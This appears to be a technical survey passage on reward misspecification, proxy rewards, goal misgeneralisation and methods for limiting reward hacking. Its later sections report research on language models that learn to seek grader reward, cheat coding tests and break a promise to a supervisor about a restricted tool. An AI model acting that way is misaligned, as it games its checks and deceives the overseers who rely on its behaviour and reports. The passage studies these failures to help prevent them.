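A designer who can't get more information about the intended reward can still leave part of the decision to a person. Song and Marrero's method recommends a set of actions in each state, such that any sequence of choices from these sets keeps regret within a fixed limit under every plausible model. They applied it to treatments for high blood pressure, using models that differed in how patients' blood pressure and cholesterol would develop. They set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, about 11 days in full health. Within that limit, the method could offer a choice to 93.6 percent of the roughly 32 million American adults who had more than one admissible treatment. Sets built without accounting for uncertainty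 in the forecasts met the limit for only 0.2 percent.

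## Training on a reward that only approximates the true one

Most designers write one reward and train on it, rather than listing several candidate rewards and choosing a policy that suits them all. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how this can go wrong in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. A few of the cars are autonomous, and the designer wants short journeys for everyone. The proxy reward is average speed, which is closely related to journey times when people drive normally. After training on this proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the slip road. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars behind them could not join it. The true return was −57,380, compared with −2,280 under a reference policy modelled on human driving.

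### Why the true return turns down

Training on a proxy often helps at first and does harm only later. Suppose a packing robot makes two decisions equally often. At the bench it takes a full load or a half load, and at the gate it scans a parcel or skips the scan. Let x be the share of full loads and y the share of skipped scans, so each policy is a point in the unit square. The proxy, parcels per hour, is 2x + y. Skipping scans loses parcels, so the true return is 2x − y.

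| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Every load is full | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy raises x twice as fast as y. The true return improves at first because the gain from fuller loads outweighs the loss from skipped scans. Once every load is full, the robot can raise the proxy only by skipping more scans, and the true return falls.

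*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* extends this explanation to general Markov decision processes. (Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The square becomes the polytope of occupancies, and the two rewards become directions in it. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the training path raises the true return. Each time the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. The proxy return also rises less per unit of distance after each turn, which makes later stretches riskier.

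The same paper found that the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of its experiments, which used small grids, cliff walks, trees and randomly generated environments. The proxies were mixtures of the true reward and a second random reward, so this figure is weak evidence of how often proxies that people write will fail.

### Small errors and large regret

A proxy learned from data can be accurate on average and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose the warehouse robot works on the rubber mats, where it cannot fall, and a designer fits a reward model to recordings of it. The robot shoves a shelf in one recorded step in 1,000, and the remaining steps are half careful and half fast. The model correctly assigns a reward of 2 to a careful step and 3 to a fast one, but it assigns 4 to a shove, whose true reward is −5.

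The model's average error is 9/1,000, or 0.009. A robot trained on it will shove a shelf at every step, for which the model predicts a return of 40 but the true return is −50. Fast driving would have earned a true return of 30, so the regret is 80. Halving the number of shoves in the recordings would halve the average error but leave the regret at 80.

The average error weights each kind of step by how often it occurs in the recordings, while the regret depends on how often the trained robot takes it. Training raised the share of steps that were shoves from 0.001 to 1. Testing the model on more recordings of the old policy would not have revealed the danger, because shoves are just as rare there.

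### Treating the written reward as evidence

One remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and to interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, *Inverse Reward Design*, 2017). If that environment contained no lava, the designer's failure to penalise lava does not show that lava is harmless.

Their model assumes that the reward of a run is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote and φ̃(w̃) the average feature totals of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

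P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃(w̃)).

A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w* · φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up exp(β w* · φ̃(v)) over all the weights v that the designer could have written.

Suppose the warehouse designer chose between two proxies on the original floor, where falls are possible, and picked the one that makes the robot drive carefully. Careful driving returns 20. Fast driving returns 15 if a fast step is worth 3, and 25 if it is worth 5. With β = 0.2, the designer would pick the careful proxy with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73 percent, if a fast step is worth 3, and 27 percent if it is worth 5. If both values were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 73 percent sure that a fast step is worth 3. It has learned nothing about yellow tape, because that floor had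 none and the weight on tape is therefore multiplied by zero under either proxy.

Computing the normalizing constant Z exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies and plans for each. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over runs, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Here the robot computes how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from an expert.

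Planning with the average of these rewards would discard the uncertainty. The robot instead draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … and picks the run with the largest value of

Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

This planner assumes the worst sampled reward separately at each step. Using a single worst reward for the whole run performed worse in a preliminary test. It would be less cautious, because few sampled rewards are pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. Like any max-min rule, the planner also needs a common zero point for the rewards. The researchers tried three, and the average feature totals from training worked best.

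They tested the method on grid maps with a target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. It avoided the lava, while a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true one could drive through it. In another version, one sensor read lava as the target and another read it as grass. Their readings had always matched in training, so the robot could not tell which sensor the reward was meant to depend on, and it headed for a target that both identified.

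A harder version had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical readings per cell. Inverse reward design still helped when the designer fitted the proxy directly to those readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the proxy literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Inference became harder for inverse reward design because it represents rewards as weighted sums of the readings, and the classifier's labels are not weighted sums.

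These tests did not involve real designers, whose mistakes may be more systematic than the formula assumes. The robot is also cautious about anything new, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Inverse reward design requires a model of the training environment and a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation to the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only a reference policy, such as current practice, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the steps this policy takes. They call a proxy with correlation r > 0 an *r-correlated proxy*. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

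The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. It still allows the proxy to be very wrong where the reference policy rarely goes. In the shelf example, the model and the true reward correlate at 0.86 over the recorded steps, yet optimising the model is disastrous.

The natural precaution is to penalise policies for departing from the reference policy. Let μ be the occupancy multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it sums to 1 and the return becomes an average reward per step. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure with the χ² divergence,

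χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_ref)² / μ_ref,

summed over all pairs of state and action. Dividing by μ_ref makes the measure very sensitive to rare behaviour. If an action's share of steps rises from 10 to 20 percent, χ² is 0.11. If it rises from 0.1 to 10.1 percent, χ² is 10, about 90 times as much. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty in training chatbots, grows only about eightfold between these cases.

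The usual penalty also compares the probabilities of actions in each state, not occupancies. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, but they can differ greatly over longer tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a limit on the loss of true return.

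For occupancies they prove such a limit. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ².

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the return under the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This is the max-min rule from the previous section. The worst reward has an exact formula, which they derive with Lagrange multipliers and check with a geometric argument that is easier to follow.

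1. Shift and rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on the steps of the reference policy. Call the results P and R. The reference policy's return is now 0 under both.
2. Let L = μ_new/μ_ref, which says how many times more often the new policy takes each kind of step. The new policy's true return is the average of L × R over the steps of the reference policy.
3. Split the true reward into R = rP + √(1 − r²)U. The correlation fixes the first part. U can be anything with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with P.
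4. Split L in the same way, into 1 + E[P]P + L′, where E[P] is the new policy's average proxy reward. The mean square of L is 1 + χ², so that of L′ is χ² − E[P]².
5. Multiply the two and average. The terms that mix P with U or L′ vanish, which leaves r·E[P] plus √(1 − r²) times the average of L′ × U. The worst U points in exactly the opposite direction to L′, which makes that average −√(χ² − E[P]²).

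If the true reward has correlation r with the proxy, and the new policy takes no step that the reference policy never takes, then

true improvement ≥ r·E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[P]²).

Suppose r = 0.7. A policy with an average proxy reward of 1 and χ² = 1.5 is certain to improve on the reference policy by at least 0.7 − 0.714 × 0.707, or about 0.20 standard deviations. For a policy with an average proxy reward of 2 and χ² = 9, the lower bound is 1.4 − 0.714 × 2.236, or about −0.20. The second policy is therefore not guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, even though its proxy reward is twice that of the first.

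For the robot that shoves shelves, r is 0.86, the average proxy reward is about 3.0 and χ² is 999. These values give a bound of −13.5 standard deviations, which exactly matches the robot's loss in true reward.

Subtracting E[P]² inside the root limits the penalty to the part of the departure that does not raise the proxy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy term, √(1 − r²)/r, grows quickly as the correlation r weakens, from 0.48 at r = 0.9 to 3.2 at r = 0.3.

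Liu and colleagues also give a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, where only the weights can vary in the worst case. This restriction makes the rule less pessimistic and lets the designer see which features the policy is most exposed to.

### Results in five environments

Both groups tested their methods on five tasks:

- In *traffic*, the proxy rewards speed where the true reward penalises journey time.
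- In *pandemic*, a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- In *glucose*, the proxy counts the cost of treatment and the true reward counts the patient's health risk.
- In *tomato*, a robot waters plants on a grid but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appears to be watered.
- In *chatbot*, a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

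The table gives the median true returns that Laidlaw and colleagues report. The two penalties are KL on action probabilities and χ² on occupancies.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
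| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every task, and training with the occupancy penalty did better in every task. However, these results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true return, and a designer who cannot see the true return could not choose it this way.

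Liu and colleagues retrained ORPO and compared it with the max-min method. They used Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policies, but measured different returns for them. The worst-case columns show the return, in standard deviations, under the least favourable correlated reward, and exclude steps that the reference policy never takes.

| Task | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
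|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

In all five tasks, the max-min method has a better worst case than ORPO and a higher true return than the reference policy. ORPO's true return is higher than the max-min method's in three tasks but lower than the reference policy's in the pandemic task.

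However, every worst case in the table is negative. The reference policy scores 0 by construction, so an optimal max-min policy cannot score below 0. The trained policies are therefore some way from the optimum of their own objective, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of them improves on the reference policy. The version with known features reached positive worst cases, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic, but these fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward could depend on features that the designer had left out. That version's true returns, −675 in traffic and −9.9 in pandemic, were better than those of the general max-min method.

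For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried a *reward ensemble*, in which they fine-tuned five copies of the small reward model with different random seeds and trained the chatbot on their average score. The true return was 16.12, the smallest improvement of the three methods, although the proxy return was the highest. The ensemble's worst case was below the max-min method's. Averaging removes errors that differ between the copies, but all five started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons, so they probably share many errors. An ensemble can still supply a better proxy for the other methods to use.

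### Choosing the correlation

The guarantee depends on the correlation r, which the designer usually does not know. If experts can give the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's steps, the designer can estimate r and calculate a confidence interval. With 100 independent steps and a measured correlation of 0.7, the usual 95 percent interval is 0.58 to 0.79. At the lower end, the guaranteed improvement in the first example above falls from 0.20 to about 0.01. Steps from a single run tend to resemble each other, so the designer should draw them from many runs.

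Without any such labels, Liu and colleagues trained policies with r = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and kept the one with the best worst case. They chose r = 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomato and chatbot. The procedure is imperfect because a higher assumed r makes the worst case look better for any policy with a positive average proxy reward. In the glucose task, r = 0.8 would have given a true return of −33,300, compared with −48,200 for the chosen 0.9.

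The max-min method's performance depends heavily on the choice of r. Across nine values of r in each of four tasks, the trained policy had a lower true return than the reference policy in 23 of 36 cases. In the tomato task, the reference policy had a true return of 5.96, while the trained policy had 8.24 with r = 0.4, 0.13 with r = 0.1, and 0.37 with r = 0.9.

Training with a high r relies too much on the proxy, so poor results there are expected. A low r should only keep the policy close to the reference policy, so the failures at r = 0.1 suggest that the training or the estimate of χ² went wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about r. Before using the trained policy, a designer should compare it with the reference policy on a sample of true evaluations, whatever the value of r.

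### States the reference policy never visits

The correlation doesn't cover steps that the reference policy never takes. The reward for those steps could be arbitrarily low, and the guarantee does not apply to a policy that takes even one of them. In theory, χ² becomes infinite for such a policy, which would keep it from taking these steps, but the algorithm has to estimate the ratio L and may fail to detect that a step is new.

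Both methods estimate L with a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's steps from those of the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained it. In the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4, the level expected from random guessing. With more training, the loss fell below 0.2. The share of steps that the reference policy never takes then dropped from 0.038 to 0.018 percent for ORPO, and the max-min policy took none that the discriminator could detect. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such steps under any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them.

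The tomato grid is small enough to count new steps directly. On familiar steps, ORPO with the better discriminator has a worst case of −1.09, compared with −1.37 for max-min. However, 0.003 percent of ORPO's steps are new, compared with 0.001 percent of max-min's. Max-min has the better overall worst case only if a new step could be worse than about −13,500 standard deviations. It may be reasonable to worry about a loss that large when a robot could start a fire, but not when it might only miss a tomato.

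### Stopping early

A simpler precaution is to stop training before the true return starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule that requires only θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance between successive policies' occupancies falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector.

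For the packing robot, the proxy's direction (2, 1) has length 2.24 and is 53 degrees from the true reward. The threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or 1.79. On the first stretch the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. On the second it gains only 1, so training stops at the turn, where the true return peaks at 1.25. The best policy, which takes full loads and scans everything, would earn 2. Stopping prevents the true return from falling but cannot lead the robot to a policy with a lower proxy return.

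When the limit on the angle was correct, the rule prevented the downturn in every experiment. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, because it guards against every reward within that limit. The average loss of true return ranged from about 10 percent in random environments, where the median loss was close to zero, to 44 percent in cliff walks.

Setting θ too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low can remove the protection entirely. For example, if the packing robot's designer believed the angle was at most 25 degrees, the threshold would be 0.95 and training would run to the end. Designers can use expert evaluations of the true reward to estimate the angle, just as they can to estimate r.

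## Choosing training environments that tell similar goals apart

A learner can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives in training is correct. Suppose a designer trains a simulated mouse in mazes, giving it a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A policy that looks for the cheese and a policy that heads for the corner take the same paths and earn the same return. If the cheese is later placed somewhere else, the cheese-seeking policy still finds it, but the corner-seeking policy navigates the unfamiliar maze skilfully and goes to the top-left corner instead.

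This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the learner keeps its abilities but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one the designer rewarded. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call this different goal, here "go to the corner", a *proxy goal*. A proxy goal happens to call for the same behaviour as the true reward in most training environments. It differs from a proxy reward in that nobody writes it down or trains the learner on it.

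The training rewards fit both goals, so which one the mouse learns depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. The corner is in the same place in every maze, so a network can learn to reach it without learning to recognise cheese.

Changing the mix of training environments is a more direct remedy than changing the bias, for the same reason that watching a demonstrator in several environments narrows the feasible set. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Separating the two goals in just 2 percent of the training levels prevented the failure.

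### Rare levels and average return

How large that share has to be depends on what the training maximises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a family of environments, called *levels*, with the same states and actions. In the maze, a level fixes the walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese. The policy can see which level it is in. They define two kinds of level:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true reward.
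- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true regret of more than C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner does not distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. Placing the cheese elsewhere usually does, unless it lies on the only route to the corner.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is α close to 0 and β close to 1. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels, and a real training run only gets within some distance ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, then some policy within ε of the best average training return

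- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- has a true regret of more than βC there.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, and the mouse gets a return of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. The corner-seeking policy has an average return of 0.99. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible may therefore stop at this policy. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the policy's regret is 1.

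The proof generalizes this calculation using a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average training loss is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels.

The theorem shows that such a policy would score well enough, but not that training will find it. Exact maximization would rule out the corner-seeking policy whenever α is positive, because that policy falls 0.01 short of the maximum. In practice, a shortfall that small is hard to distinguish from a trained policy's other imperfections.

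### Why the largest regret cannot ignore them

Now suppose an adversary sees the mouse's policy and picks the maze where its regret is largest. Against the corner-seeking policy, the adversary moves the cheese, and the regret is 1 however rare such mazes were. Training against this adversary applies the minimax regret rule to levels instead of candidate rewards. The designer looks for the policy π that achieves

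min over π of max over levels θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)],

where V(π, θ) is the policy's true return in level θ and V*(θ) is the best possible return there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of this minimum, its expected regret in deployment is at most ε, whatever the mix of levels.

1. The policy sees the level, so one policy can combine the best behaviour for every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere, and the minimum is therefore 0.
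2. A policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in its worst level, and so in every level.
3. The average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε.

The argument does not depend on the share α. Max-min return would not give the same protection. If walls completely enclose the cheese in one maze, every policy's lowest return is 0, so max-min return ranks the corner-seeking policy equal to every other policy.

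The guarantee requires the policy to observe the features that distinguish the levels. If the cheese is in one of two places, and the mouse cannot see it and has time to visit only one, the mouse's best option is to toss a coin. The smallest possible worst-case regret is then 0.5, and the guarantee is weaker by that amount. The guarantee also requires the adversary to find the worst level. If the adversary falls short, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall.

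The other two conditions concern the training environments. First, the designer must be able to train on the levels that matter in deployment, since the theorem does not cover a maze outside the family. Second, the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it can be wrong there, because designers tend to make mistakes in unusual cases, as with the unforeseen lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work.

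### Searching for levels with high regret

*Regret-based environment design*, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the ideal adversary with a search for levels where the current policy performs far below its potential. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods. *Prioritised level replay* keeps a store of levels and alternates between two steps:

1. Draw new levels from the original training distribution, estimate the policy's regret on each, and store those with the highest regret.
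2. Draw levels from the store, train on them and update their regret estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, adds a third step. It makes small random edits to the levels the agent has just trained on, estimates the regret on the edited versions and stores those with high regret. Once the search has found one maze that exposes the corner-seeking policy, ACCEL can fill the store with similar mazes.

Both methods require the value of the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, then subtracts the agent's current average return. For comparison, the experiments also include an exact calculation that solves each level with a graph algorithm. This is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

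### Results in three games

The researchers built three grid games and compared these methods with *domain randomisation*, which trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent and tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the share at which domain randomisation began to produce the intended behaviour.

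| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using up a key each time | Collect keys | About 10% |

With fewer distinguishing levels, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, but they scored highly on the proxy goal in the test levels because they had learned to navigate towards the wrong thing. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.

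In the corner game, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. As the theory predicted, the methods succeeded because in most cases their search picked distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would have.

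Each of the other methods failed once the share of distinguishing levels was low enough, although in the theory this share does not matter. Prioritised replay can only store levels it has already drawn, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In further tests with edits that could do this, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. A designer who uses such a search should therefore make sure its edits can change the features that might separate the goals, such as the position of the cheese.

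The other weakness was estimating regret. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. In levels with so few chests, the agent rarely earned a high return by chance, so the highest return on record was too low to give a good estimate of regret. If an agent has always failed in a level, its estimated regret there is zero, and the search discards a level that the agent needs.

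A further test used 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels succeeded with the cheese in a larger part of the maze. Moving the cheese once is therefore a poor test, because an agent may succeed at that position and fail at others.

These were small games, and the researchers knew the proxy goals when they built the level generators. The results are good evidence that searching for regret can amplify rare informative levels, but weaker evidence about how to find such levels when nobody has thought of the rival goal.

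### Preparing policies for different environments

The zero in the minimax regret theorem depends on a policy that can adapt to every level. Sometimes that is impractical. A rescue team may have to rehearse its routes before it knows which roads a flood has blocked, and it can't rehearse a separate plan for every possibility. The small policy sets of Lutz and colleagues, which came up earlier, are meant for such cases. Each of the k policies chooses its actions from the current state alone, and the aim is to find the set that minimises

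max over environments M of min over the k policies of [V*(M) − V(π, M)].

The policies are not allowed to have memory. With memory, a single policy could work out which environment it was in and act as a different policy in each one.

In a 4 × 4 version of the game Frozen Lake, with seven possible layouts of holes in the ice, the best single policy had a worst-case regret of 1.00. Using two policies reduced it to zero, because layouts that require opposite actions could then use different policies.

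Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, even for one policy, by translating logic puzzles into environments. Solving a puzzle means finding true-or-false choices that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause becomes an environment, each choice becomes a state, and the environment gives a reward of 1 once an action satisfies its clause. A policy with zero regret in every environment is then a solution to the puzzle.

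The KAPS algorithm divides the environments into groups and searches for the best policy for each group. It can abandon many groupings early because adding an environment to a group never lowers the group's worst-case regret. If two environments conflict too badly, any group containing both can be ruled out. With two policies, KAPS found provably optimal sets within about 100 seconds for problems with up to about 500 states or 100 environments. It proved optimality on nine of 13 single-policy problems, compared with three for the earlier exact method.

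This approach also requires a correct reward in each environment and a complete list of environments. If the flood blocks a road and none of the listed environments includes that blockage, the calculated regret does not apply.

### Goals that training rewards cannot separate

A language model can have a proxy goal that no choice of training tasks will expose. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where a *grader*, usually automated, scores the output. The designer wants the model to do what users and developers intend, but the model might instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call *reward-seeking*.

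A reward-seeking model and a model with the intended goal earn the same reward when the grader is accurate, but the reward-seeking model earns more when the grader makes a mistake. A well-informed reward-seeker therefore never scores lower on any task, so an adversary that calculates regret from the grader's scores would not detect its flaw. The minimax regret theorem does not help because the reward is wrong in exactly those tasks where the goals differ.

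In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about the grader and test whether its behaviour changes to match. They train two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents state that the grader prefers one coding style while developers prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy tends to use the style that its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the developers'.

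The method needs the two parties' preferences to conflict. In preliminary tests, documents about only one party's preference changed behaviour by about the same amount whichever party they described, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers checked the method by training one model to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party for each model.

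They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed little.

A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete the task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

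| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the later version looks more honest than the earlier one. An evaluator who tested only models that believed honesty was rewarded would trust the wrong version.

In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original level, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

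*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

### When more variety favours reward-seeking

The usual advice against goal misgeneralisation is to train on more varied environments. But the essay *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

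Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 10,000 training episodes, and a strategy's final strength is its initial strength times the number of episodes that reinforce it. A habit that works in only one environment starts with a strength of 1. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts at 0.01, because the model rarely tries it.

| | Strength of each local habit | Strength of reward-seeking |
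|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 environments | 10 | 100 |

If the episodes are spread over 1,000 environments, only 10 episodes reinforce each local habit, while every episode still reinforces reward-seeking. Real training is more complicated, but in the essay's toy model, enough variety can similarly make reward-seeking dominate even if it is initially very unlikely. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this requires reward-seeking to transfer to new environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills.

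Good strategies can also work across environments, including arithmetic and trying to do what the user wants. Designers recommend varied environments because variety weakens narrow habits, such as running to the corner. But variety does not determine which broad strategy replaces those habits. That depends on how likely the model was to adopt each strategy initially and on the grader's mistakes, each of which rewards the reward-seeking model more than the well-intentioned one.

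A designer should therefore be more careful about adding tasks with unreliable graders than about adding other tasks. Moving the cheese separates two goals and keeps the reward correct. Adding 1,000 coding tasks whose tests a model can cheat may remove some local tricks, but it also rewards the general strategy of finding out what the tests check.

Better graders remove the advantage of reward-seeking over the intended goal, but an accurate grader still rewards both equally. Reward-seeking is also only one of several motivations that could score well in training, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, so a designer who finds no sign of it has not ruled out the others. A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so the model can earn the reward without going against its instructions.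 Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

Neither the o3 study nor the Olmo replication isolates the effect of variety, because both compare models from different stages of training. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute and equally accurate graders, some on a few environments and others on many. The contrastive measurement could then show whether the copies trained on more environments side with the grader more often. Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), could help explain any difference, because it quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common.

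## Checking whether an objective can be learned from finite experience

Even if the designer states the objective exactly and every score is correct, the learner still has to find a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. For some objectives, no amount of experience fixed in advance can guarantee that it will find one.

The usual standard for such a guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An objective is *PAC-learnable* if some algorithm, in every environment, returns a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The designer knows these four quantities before training and can use them to work out when to stop. The designer couldn't calculate a bound that also depended on the transition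 probabilities, because those are unknown. Expected discounted return and total reward over a fixed number of steps are both PAC-learnable.

### Requirements written in temporal logic

Some requirements are hard to express as rewards. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must cross a slippery grid to a flag without stepping on water. The designer gives the robot a bonus for reaching the flag and a penalty for each step on water. If the penalty is too small, the robot takes a shortcut through the water. If it is too large, the robot never leaves its starting tile, because any move might end in a slip. In both cases, the chance of reaching the flag without stepping on water is close to zero. The range of penalties that works also shifts when the discount factor changes from 0.8 to 0.9.

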